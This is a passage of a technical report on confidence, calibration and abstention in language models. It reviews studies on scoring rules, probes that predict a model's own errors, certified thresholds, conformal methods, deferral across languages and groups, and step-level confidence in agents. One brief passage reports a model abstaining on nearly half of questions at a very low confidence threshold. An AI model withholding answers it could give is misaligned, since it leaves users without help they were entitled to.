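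A more serious doubt is whether test scores shape models as much as the argument supposes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained more and scored slightly lower. In support of the argument, Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models trained under a single fixed penalty learned to abstain well when that penalty was high. These experiments are more direct evidence that the scoring rule matters when it is part of training, but they don't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from public tests.

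Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to be careful on tests with a stated penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing everywhere else. No scoring rule can help a model that can't estimate well how likely it is to be right.

### Training a model to predict its own errors

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on whether a model can learn such an estimate. The researchers trained each of ten small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to predict how well it would do on a question before answering it.

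The questions were multiple-choice, with four or ten options, and came from three collections: academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded two quantities. One was accuracy, by which they mean the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were, wherever they were concentrated:

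consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets all the probability.

A model can score high on consistency and low on accuracy. If it gives the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its accuracy is 0.97 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the others, including the right one, its accuracy falls to 0.01 but its consistency is still 0.88.

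Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and a probe that read the final activations and output a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to bring that number close to the original model's accuracy on each question. They split each collection of questions by topic, so a model trained on biology, law and physics, for example, was tested on history, philosophy and computer science.

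Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation between the probe's output and accuracy was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every collection. Some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a percentage, since the way of measuring confidence changed along with the training. Still, a correlation of 0.73 on new topics means that these models contained a lot of usable information about their own errors that their stated percentages had not conveyed.

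For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on medical questions from new topics correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The difference came largely from questions on which the model reliably picked a wrong option, so accuracy was close to zero while the trained confidence was often high. The trained confidence also never fell below 0.25, the level of a random guess among four options, although the model did worse than chance on many questions.

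On arithmetic, the same model's confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. However, the topic was only partly new to the model, because the test questions were easy multiplications and the training questions had included easy additions and harder multiplications. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medicine and academic subjects, confidence again followed consistency. The confidence of models trained on those two collections followed consistency in every test, including arithmetic.

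They checked this explanation by measuring how similar each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the trained confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49. Models learned to match their confidence to consistency early in training. They learned to match it to accuracy later, and only for questions like those they had trained on.

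Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to introspection, because the model uses a property of its own internal state that exists for any question. The second is more like what an outside observer could learn by marking the model's answers, such as that it is good at multiplication but bad at skin diseases. Moon's results fit this second description. He trained one open model, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain on trivia questions that it would probably get wrong. It chose when to abstain no better than a version trained on a different model's errors, which suggests that it had learned which questions are generally hard. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did gain slightly from training on its own errors, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

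Errors that a model repeats with confidence are hard to catch. Suppose the recommended dose of a drug changed recently and most of the training text gives the old one. The model learned the old dose the same way it learned thousands of correct doses. Its probabilities are concentrated on one answer, so semantic entropy is low. A probe trained on other subjects to predict accuracy will mostly detect that concentration and give a high confidence score. There may be nothing inside the model that distinguishes this answer from a true one, because the model learned both from text and has no separate access to the facts.

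Training on marked answers can help if the marked questions include ones about recent dose changes, or something close to them. An operator who wants to use confidence to find firmly held errors in a particular field therefore needs questions from that field with known answers. Elsewhere, consistency is still a useful signal. The better a model knows a subject, the more of its consistent answers are right, and the signal transferred across all the collections Yax and colleagues tried.

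The tests covered only small models, compressed to fit on one graphics processor, answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A model that reasons at length or looks up sources might detect some errors that it could not detect in a single pass. The argument that a false belief can look the same as a true one inside a model doesn't depend on the model's size, but larger models may hold fewer false beliefs.

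### Do models act on their confidence?

A model that estimates its accuracy well still has to use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech tested this on four models that leading developers had released in 2025, one of which was OpenAI's. They used default settings and did not intend the results as a ranking. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the prompt mentioned no penalty for wrong answers. It also shows the results with a simple check, in which the model answered twice and the system withheld the answer if the model judged its two replies inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so they may be off by a point.

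| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Three of the models answered nearly every question. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of them, and seems to have chosen fairly well which ones to decline. When it was prompted to make its best guess every time, the share of questions it got right rose only from 37% to 46%. This suggests that about a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 55% of those it had given.

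For the other three models, the consistency check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds but also reduced right answers by 7 to 13 percentage points. The models' own responses therefore contained considerable information about which answers were wrong, and most of the models weren't using it to abstain. The check also illustrates the incentive to guess, because it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would leave it out.

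Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, all four models scored better than when the prompt omitted the rule. Grok 4 improved from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, as the rule requires. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be right.

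In *I-CALM*, academic researchers Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different prompt. They told GPT-5 mini that a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also asked it for a confidence score and added a few principles about honesty and evidence. Their questions came from PopQA, a collection that emphasizes obscure facts.

| Prompt to GPT-5 mini | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of right answers kept |
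| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% |

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, so it was clearly selecting which answers to withhold, not just refusing more often. But under the announced payoffs, answering is better than abstaining only if the probability of being right, p, is above 0.7 (2p − 1 > 0.4), and the answers the model gave were right only 64.5% of the time. Its average payoff was about 0.34, much better than the −0.05 it would have earned with the plain prompt, but less than the 0.4 it would have earned by never answering.

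Zong and colleagues also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by its stated confidence and kept the top 56%. These had an error rate of 32%, slightly lower than with the full prompt, so stated confidence was a reasonable guide to this model's errors. The full prompt gave better-calibrated confidence, with an ECE of 0.10 over all questions instead of 0.17. It also selected answers better than stated confidence did on the other two models they tested.

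A model may abstain more often without following the stated rule, so Moon designed his study to separate the two. He tested twelve versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 short factual questions. He varied the threshold in the prompt and, separately, whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

Adding that line at a threshold of 0.75 raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though at 93% it had little room to rise. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points as the threshold went up. Offering the option to abstain therefore had a much larger effect than the threshold that was supposed to govern the decision.

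Moon also compared decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model that applies the rule to a fixed estimate of its accuracy cannot decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. The models did so on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case.

One possible cause is that the models had no usable estimate to compare with the threshold. To test this, Moon gave the models their own answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. He scored how much their choices shifted with the threshold, from 0 for no shift to 1 for the shift the rule prescribes, and the average was 0.04. Supplying the estimate therefore didn't make the models follow the rule, although some of the models' choices also depended on their own assessment of the answer. Two somewhat larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but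 when they had no supplied probability for their answers, raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

These results don't transfer directly to the largest models, which did respond to the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Large models can also err by abstaining too often. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. Among the open models, larger size sometimes helped. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, earned more than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the twelve small versions managed.

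Small models show uncertainty more reliably by changing their answers than by choosing "I don't know." Aravindan and Kejriwal asked four of them multiple-choice questions twice, adding an "I don't know" option the second time. The models rarely chose it. On one set of questions, a model changed only 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" but changed 21 others to a different option. Counting any change of answer as an abstention reduced wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 20%, but also withheld right answers to another 9%.

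Moon likewise found that a program outside the model could use the model's confidence better than the model did. He adjusted P(True) using questions with known answers and had a program release only answers whose adjusted value exceeded 0.5. The program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line and the same threshold, the models had answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. But the adjustment worked less well on other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to the more obscure PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, so many of the released answers were wrong that releasing none would have scored higher.

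## Can a confidence threshold limit errors, and does handing cases to people work?

An operator who applies a confidence threshold from outside the model, as Moon's program did, has to decide where to set it. If the confidence scores are accurate, Chow's cost rule gives the threshold directly. If they aren't, the operator can measure how often answers above each candidate threshold are wrong, using held-out cases, which have known answers and weren't used to train the model.

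### Choosing a threshold

The operator runs the model on the held-out cases, grades the answers, and computes coverage and selective risk at each candidate threshold. To keep selective risk at or below 5%, the operator would naturally choose the lowest threshold that does so, since it lets the system answer the most cases. The scores don't have to be calibrated for this, but they must rank most right answers above most wrong ones.

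A threshold that keeps errors within a limit on a sample can exceed that limit on new cases. The sample's error rate differs from the true rate by chance, and picking the lowest threshold that passes favours thresholds whose sample error rates are low by chance. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for every option on a list the developer supplies. The interfaces sorted 1,000 requests to a voice assistant by what the user wanted, in each of 51 languages. For each language, the researchers fitted a threshold to a 5% error rate on a random half of the requests and applied it to the other half. The error rate on the second half was above 5% about half the time, as expected for a threshold set right at the limit.

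An operator who needs 5% to be a ceiling has to leave a margin, and statistics can supply its size. Suppose that n answers above a threshold contain no errors. If the true error rate is r, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this probability drops to 0.05:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the earlier figure of about 300 error-free cases for a 1% limit, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. Only answered cases count towards n, so at 25% coverage the tester has to mark 1,200 cases to get 300 answered ones.

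Errors raise the price. One error among 300 answers moves the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and three errors move it to about 2.6%. (The general formula, the Clopper–Pearson limit, finds the error rate at which seeing so few errors would have a probability of 0.05.)

Trying many thresholds also raises the number of cases needed, because each threshold is another chance to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% chance of a lucky pass by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, so the upper limit on the error rate after n error-free cases rises from 3/n to 6/n, and showing a limit of 1% takes about 600 error-free cases. Fixed-sequence testing needs fewer cases. It starts at the strictest threshold, works downwards and stops at the first failure, which allows the full 5% at every step. Yao and colleagues compared the two methods for 50 thresholds,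 a 5% limit on the error rate and 90% confidence. The simple correction needed at least 122 answered cases, and fixed-sequence testing needed at least 45.

### A certificate for small models

In August 2026, Shen tested such certificates in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, using eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge has grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA has wrong options that reflect common misconceptions. Each model gave an answer and rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For each of the 22 model and question-set pairs, Shen used 200 questions to look for a threshold that kept selective risk within a limit with 95% confidence, then measured the result on the remaining questions.

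| Model and questions | Accuracy on all questions | AUROC | Coverage at a 20% limit | Selective risk measured | Coverage at a 10% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.66 | 99.8% | 8.1% | No certificate |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.58 | 93.3% | 10.8% | No certificate |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.63 | 43.6% | 14.2% | No certificate |
| The other 19 pairings | 22–89% | 0.47–0.64 | No certificate | – | No certificate |

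The thresholds barely lowered the error rate on ARC. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.2% of all the questions wrong and 8.1% of those it answered, so its certificate mostly reflects how accurate the model already was without the threshold. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where the threshold removed a substantial share of the errors, and there the system deferred more than half of the questions.

The failure at 10% is partly due to sample size. A model that gets 16 of 200 questions wrong has an observed error rate of 8%, but the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 12%, even before any correction for trying several thresholds. With more questions, Qwen2.5-14B might well have received a 10% certificate on ARC. Luck also matters. Gemma 3 12B received no certificate at 20%, although it got 89.2% of the ARC questions right, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B. Accepting every answer would have given an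 error rate of 10.8%, so the cause must be the 200 questions drawn or a stricter correction for the number of thresholds tried.

The scores were also coarse, which more questions would not have fixed. The models could choose among 101 values but used about 20 on average, and the median score was between 80 and 100 in every pairing. A threshold can only separate answers with different scores. Suppose a model gives a score of 100 to 30% of its answers and 95 to another 60%, and 12% of the answers are wrong at each score. The operator can set coverage at 30% or 90% but nowhere in between, and the error rate is 12% either way.

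As with model B, recalibration doesn't help, and some kinds make the problem worse. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the data, merged the 20 or so values into about five. Shen instead used Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each confidence score by one fitted number and adds another. The added number matters for weak models because it can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B's stated confidence on TruthfulQA was high, but only 22.4% of its answers were right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below about 0.28. Platt scaling brought it down to 0.06, but the model still had no usable threshold.

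A finer-grained score allows more choices of threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses semantic entropy from ten sampled answers as its score and calibrates the threshold on half of each dataset. The table shows coverage on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, averaged over the random splits that yielded a threshold.

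| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage at a 5% limit | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 66% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 39% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35% | 4% (14 of 100 splits) | 13% | 47% | 65% |

The two studies used different questions and different amounts of calibration data, so the better score doesn't explain all of the difference in results. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for trying many thresholds, but their experiments omit this correction. They cite fixed-sequence testing as the reason, but that method stops at the first failure, while their published procedure checks every threshold and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Average error rates still mostly stayed under the limit. However, when a model rarely produces a threshold that passes, the ones it does produce are more likely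 to have passed by luck. Vicuna 13B exceeded the 5% limit: in the 14 splits that produced a threshold, the answers above it were wrong 5.5% of the time on average.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can instead train the model to decide for itself when to abstain. One method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with an external threshold on the same starting models, setting the threshold so that both methods answered the same share of questions. TruthRL made fewer errors on average.

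To find out why, they split the gain into the part that came from choosing well which answers to withhold and the part that came from answering better. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and then withholds 300 answers, of which 240 would have been wrong. That leaves 160 errors among 700 answers, so withholding lowers the error rate from 40% to 23%. If training also turned a net 35 wrong answers into right ones, 125 errors would remain, and answering better would have lowered the rate further, to 18%. Across nine combinations of model and question set, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's whole advantage over that threshold therefore came from answering better.

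That suggested a simpler approach of training the model only for accuracy and using a threshold on a probe to decide when to abstain. The table gives average selective risk at the coverage of each of three trained methods.

| Method that trains abstention | Its own selective risk | Original model, threshold on semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, threshold on a probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
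| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The recipe beat TruthRL by an average of only 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. That lead came from one reasoning model, and the recipe did marginally worse on the other two models. Accuracy training also tended to weaken the model's own confidence signals, much as in Aravindan and Kejriwal's fine-tuning experiments, though a probe refitted after training still performed well.

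The stronger argument for the threshold is that the operator can adjust it, so a hospital and a trivia app could run the same model at different coverages (the share of questions it answers). By contrast, retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

### What conformal methods promise

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a set of answers instead of a single answer. For an image classifier, the method might use 99 held-out images with known labels. It scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, then takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the method returns every label with a probability of at least 0.2 (1 minus 0.8) for a new image. The earlier image, with 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "fox", gets the set {cat, dog}.

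The set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 0.9. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the set includes the correct label at 90 of those places. In general, for a permitted miss rate α and n held-out cases, the cutoff is the score at place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. It holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate classifier produces large sets.

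Researchers call the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer "coverage". This report uses "hit rate" instead, to avoid confusion with the share of cases a system answers. A 90% hit rate is an average over all cases, so a system that answers when the set holds one label and defers otherwise can be wrong on more than 10% of the cases it answers. Suppose 60 of 100 cases get a single label and 40 get the full list of labels. The full lists always contain the right answer, so all ten permitted misses can fall among the 60 answered cases, which gives a selective risk of 17%.

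In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to free-text questions, where the possible answers cannot all be listed. They rank held-out questions by the model's uncertainty about its own answers, measured for instance by the average probability of each answer's tokens. The operator picks the share of questions the system should answer, say 60%, and sets the threshold at that point in the ranking. By the same argument about ranks, the system answers a new question with probability at least 0.6 and less than 0.6 + 1/(n + 1).

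This limits how often the system abstains, and Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get from there to correctness:

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) · P(right) / P(answered)

If the model answers half of the held-out questions correctly, and 90% of those answers fall on the accepted side of the threshold, the result is 0.9 · 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75. The published bound is slightly lower because it accounts for the 1/(n + 1) term.

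The guarantee about how often the system answers follows exactly from the ranks. The guarantee about correctness seems weaker than presented, because the derivation treats the accuracy measured on the held-out questions as the true accuracy. With 200 questions and an accuracy near one half, the measured accuracy could easily be off by 7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also adjusted the confidence scores using the model's internal activations. On average over six question sets, 75% of the answers their system gave were right, the best result among the methods they compared.

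### When the cases change

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. When they don't, according to *C-GRPO* (2026), the hit rate falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which ranges from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.2, a guaranteed hit rate of 90% drops to 70%. Operators rarely know this distance, and estimating it takes a good sample of the new cases.

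Translating the same questions into other languages is a clean test of whether a confidence threshold still works when the language changes. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) fitted thresholds on English data for a 5% error rate and applied them unchanged to eleven other languages. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, selective risk (the error rate among the answers the threshold lets through) was 2.3–5.1% in English for the six models that could be assessed, but 7.8–12.4% in German and French, both widely used languages. Conformal sets, which are sets of possible answers, were built to include the correct answer 90% of the time. They did so 90–92% of the time in English but only 65–76% of the time in a group made up of Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu.

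On the other task, sorting requests to a voice assistant, selective risk stayed near the target in most languages, but the systems answered far fewer requests. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, answered 46.8% of the English requests and 10.8% of the Swahili ones. An operator who watched only the error rate would not notice how few requests were being answered.

Thresholds can fail just as badly on a new subject as in a new language. Shen took thresholds chosen on the science questions to limit errors to 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those answers wrong.

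A threshold can lose its guarantee even when the cases stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model fixed but changed the model's temperature setting or its quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Either change alters the scores, so the guarantee no longer holds for a threshold fitted before the change. An operator who switches to a cheaper version of the same model needs to calibrate again.

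The standard fix is to recalibrate on the new cases, which requires labelled data. Yao and colleagues tried to certify a separate threshold for each language at a 5% limit. With 150 labelled requests per language, they succeeded in about 30% of trials on the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces. With 500, they succeeded in 87% of trials on Microsoft's interface and 78% on Perplexity's, but only 18% on OpenAI's.

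### Who gets deferred

An average hit rate can hide a weak group, just as average accuracy hid the critical cases: 95% for four-fifths of the cases and 70% for the rest averages out at exactly 90%. Abstention can make such differences larger, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Invented figures for a medical classifier show how this can happen:

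| Patients | Right and wrong, all cases | Right and wrong, above the threshold | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 810 and 90 | 700 and 20 | 90% | 97% |
| Group B | 60 and 40 | 25 and 25 | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 870 and 130 | 725 and 45 | 87% | 94% |

The threshold raised overall accuracy by 7 points but lowered accuracy for group B by 10. In group A, the wrong answers mostly had low confidence, so abstaining removed them. In group B, many wrong answers had high confidence, so abstaining removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

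Confident errors can arise when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose that most training images of sick patients came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a mark in the corner of each image. The classifier may learn to treat the mark as a sign of disease. Healthy patients scanned there would then get a confident wrong diagnosis that no confidence threshold will catch.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains on any cases. They trained such models with group distributionally robust optimization, according to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). This method minimizes the average loss for the worst group instead of the average over everyone. It requires a group label for each training example, and Jones and colleagues describe training with far fewer of these labels as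 an open problem.

They left open what happens when groups differ in coverage, the measure on which Yao and colleagues found the largest differences. At a threshold of 0.9, all three interfaces had a selective risk (the error rate among answered requests) of at most 8.2% in any language, but they answered a larger share of requests in English than in any other language. OpenAI's interface gave the correct reading of "hey siri what's the time" a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. It would have handled the English request and passed the other two to a person, although it had interpreted all three correctly.

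Some of this gap is justified, since the models were less accurate in most other languages. To rule out accuracy as the explanation, Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. English requests still cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average. On OpenAI's interface, expected calibration error (ECE) in other languages differed from that in English by at most 1.8 points, so a calibration check would not have revealed the gap.

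Machine-translating requests into English before the model processed them cut the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close it. With each threshold fitted to the same 5% error rate, English coverage was 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better in English. Separate conformal thresholds brought the hit rate to 90% in every language on average. But on OpenAI's interface, they widened the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of sets with a single label from 30 points to 51, partly because the interface rounded its probabilities to two decimals.

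### What happens after deferral

Deferral can help or harm a Swahili speaker, depending on the person who takes over, and Yao and colleagues did not measure waiting times or outcomes. Deferral reduces errors only if the reviewer makes fewer errors than the model on the deferred cases. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a threshold defers 200 cases, including 60 of those 100. A reviewer who gets 10% of the 200 wrong reduces total errors to 60. A reviewer who gets 30% wrong leaves the total at 100, so the operator pays for 200 reviews without reducing errors.

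A reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will handle deferred cases, because the model defers the hard ones. An X-ray too blurred for the model may also be too blurred for the radiologist. The radiologist's advantage there is being able to order another X-ray, which resolves uncertainty that studying the first one could not. Operators therefore need to measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, giving them whatever extra information they will have in practice.

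Reviewers also need time. At the 0.9 threshold, OpenAI's interface deferred 41% of English requests, and its top answer was right for more than half of those. Distribution shift can overwhelm a review team that was previously large enough. Jev would have deferred 53% of English requests and 89% of Swahili requests at the English threshold.

A program can use a confidence score to route cases without showing it to the reviewer, but many systems display it so that people can decide how far to trust an answer. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues argue in *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025) that researchers don't design uncertainty methods for this purpose, even when they claim to. They reviewed 40 methods for language models whose stated aim was to help users make decisions, and the 22 question sets that had been used to test at least two of those methods.

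Only two of the 22 test sets resembled real tasks that people find hard and might bring to a chatbot, and none of the 22 involved decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Only one deliberately included questions with more than one defensible answer, so the tests provided little evidence about aleatoric uncertainty. Nine of the 19 methods that had to be fitted to data had not been tested under distribution shift. These ratings involve some judgement, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute because most of the sets were trivia, exam questions or similar.

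More surprisingly, they claim that better calibration may not lead to better decisions. They cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This could happen if people give advice too little weight, so that exaggerated confidence moves them closer to the right response. They also cite work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who propose adjusting a model's confidence scores to reflect how its predictions relate to the user's. In later experiments by the same pair, on an artificial task, people made better use of scores adjusted in this way.

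Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of models that gave predictions without fluent explanations. Devic and colleagues report no experiment, and they grant that ECE and the Brier score may already be useful for automatic abstention. Their criticism therefore applies much more to the displayed confidence score than to the abstention threshold.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model that showed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking it once for the whole answer made them less confident in their own final answers. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer also lowered their confidence, and led them to click fewer links, run fewer web searches,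 and report relying more on the model and its uncertainty display. Checking less and relying more on the model is a problem when the person is a reviewer, because the case was deferred to get an independent check.

People can also stop using a tool. Devic and colleagues give the example of a system from the healthcare software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system performed poorly in use, partly because of distribution shift, and clinicians came to distrust it so much that they tried not to use it in their decisions. To find out whether displaying confidence helps, the researchers want studies that compare people who get advice with a confidence score, people who get the same advice without one, and people who decide alone. They found very few such studies for language models.

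## Can confidence warn that an AI agent is going wrong?

A system that answers one question at a time can withhold a doubtful answer, or pass it to a reviewer, before anyone acts on it. There are fewer chances to do this with an AI agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps. The agent takes an action, such as clicking a button or running code, and uses the result to choose the next one.

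Errors compound over these steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60% of the time. To complete nine such tasks in ten, it would have to be 99.8% reliable at each step.

Real steps are not independent, partly because errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half, its average per-step reliability is still 99%, but it completes 68% of the tasks rather than 60%. An agent can also notice and fix a mistake, so one wrong step doesn't always ruin the task. But an agent that opens the wrong spreadsheet at step 3 may spend the next 47 steps editing it. This doesn't lower the 60%, because that calculation already counts a single error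 as failure, but it makes the failure worse.

Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so checking the finished work may be too late. Developers usually learn the outcome only at the end of a run (one attempt at a task). They can therefore score the whole run but seldom each step, which makes it hard to test whether the agent's confidence at a particular step was justified.

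### Stated confidence at each step

The obvious approach is to ask the agent for its confidence after every step and stop it when the number gets too low. If cᵢ is the probability that step i is right, given that all the earlier ones were, then the probability that the first k steps are all right is

gₖ = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ

The approach works only if confidence drops when the model makes a mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), a small single-author study, tested this on four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solving school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, then located the first wrong step without seeing the stated confidence. It found errors in 2,017 solutions.

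Confidence barely changed when the models made an error. Their average confidence in the first wrong step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution so far fell by 10 points or more at 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared only steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated steps before the error from later ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. Comparing steps at different positions would be misleading, because late steps are more likely to follow an error and step number alone therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.7.

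The models also didn't combine their uncertainty across steps. Their confidence in the whole solution so far was almost the same as their confidence in the latest step. Where Qwen2.5-7B made errors, its confidence in the solution so far was 9 points higher than the product of its confidence in each step.

Theron did not test token probabilities or ask the models to review their steps in a separate pass, so the models may have had some information that their percentages didn't reflect. Larger models, or models trained to reason at length, may also do better.

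### Learning when to step in

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) tested agents built on two larger open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The agents wrote code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld), did household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and bought products in a simulated shop (WebShop). At every step, the researchers computed fourteen measures of uncertainty, including token probabilities, several kinds of entropy and P(True).

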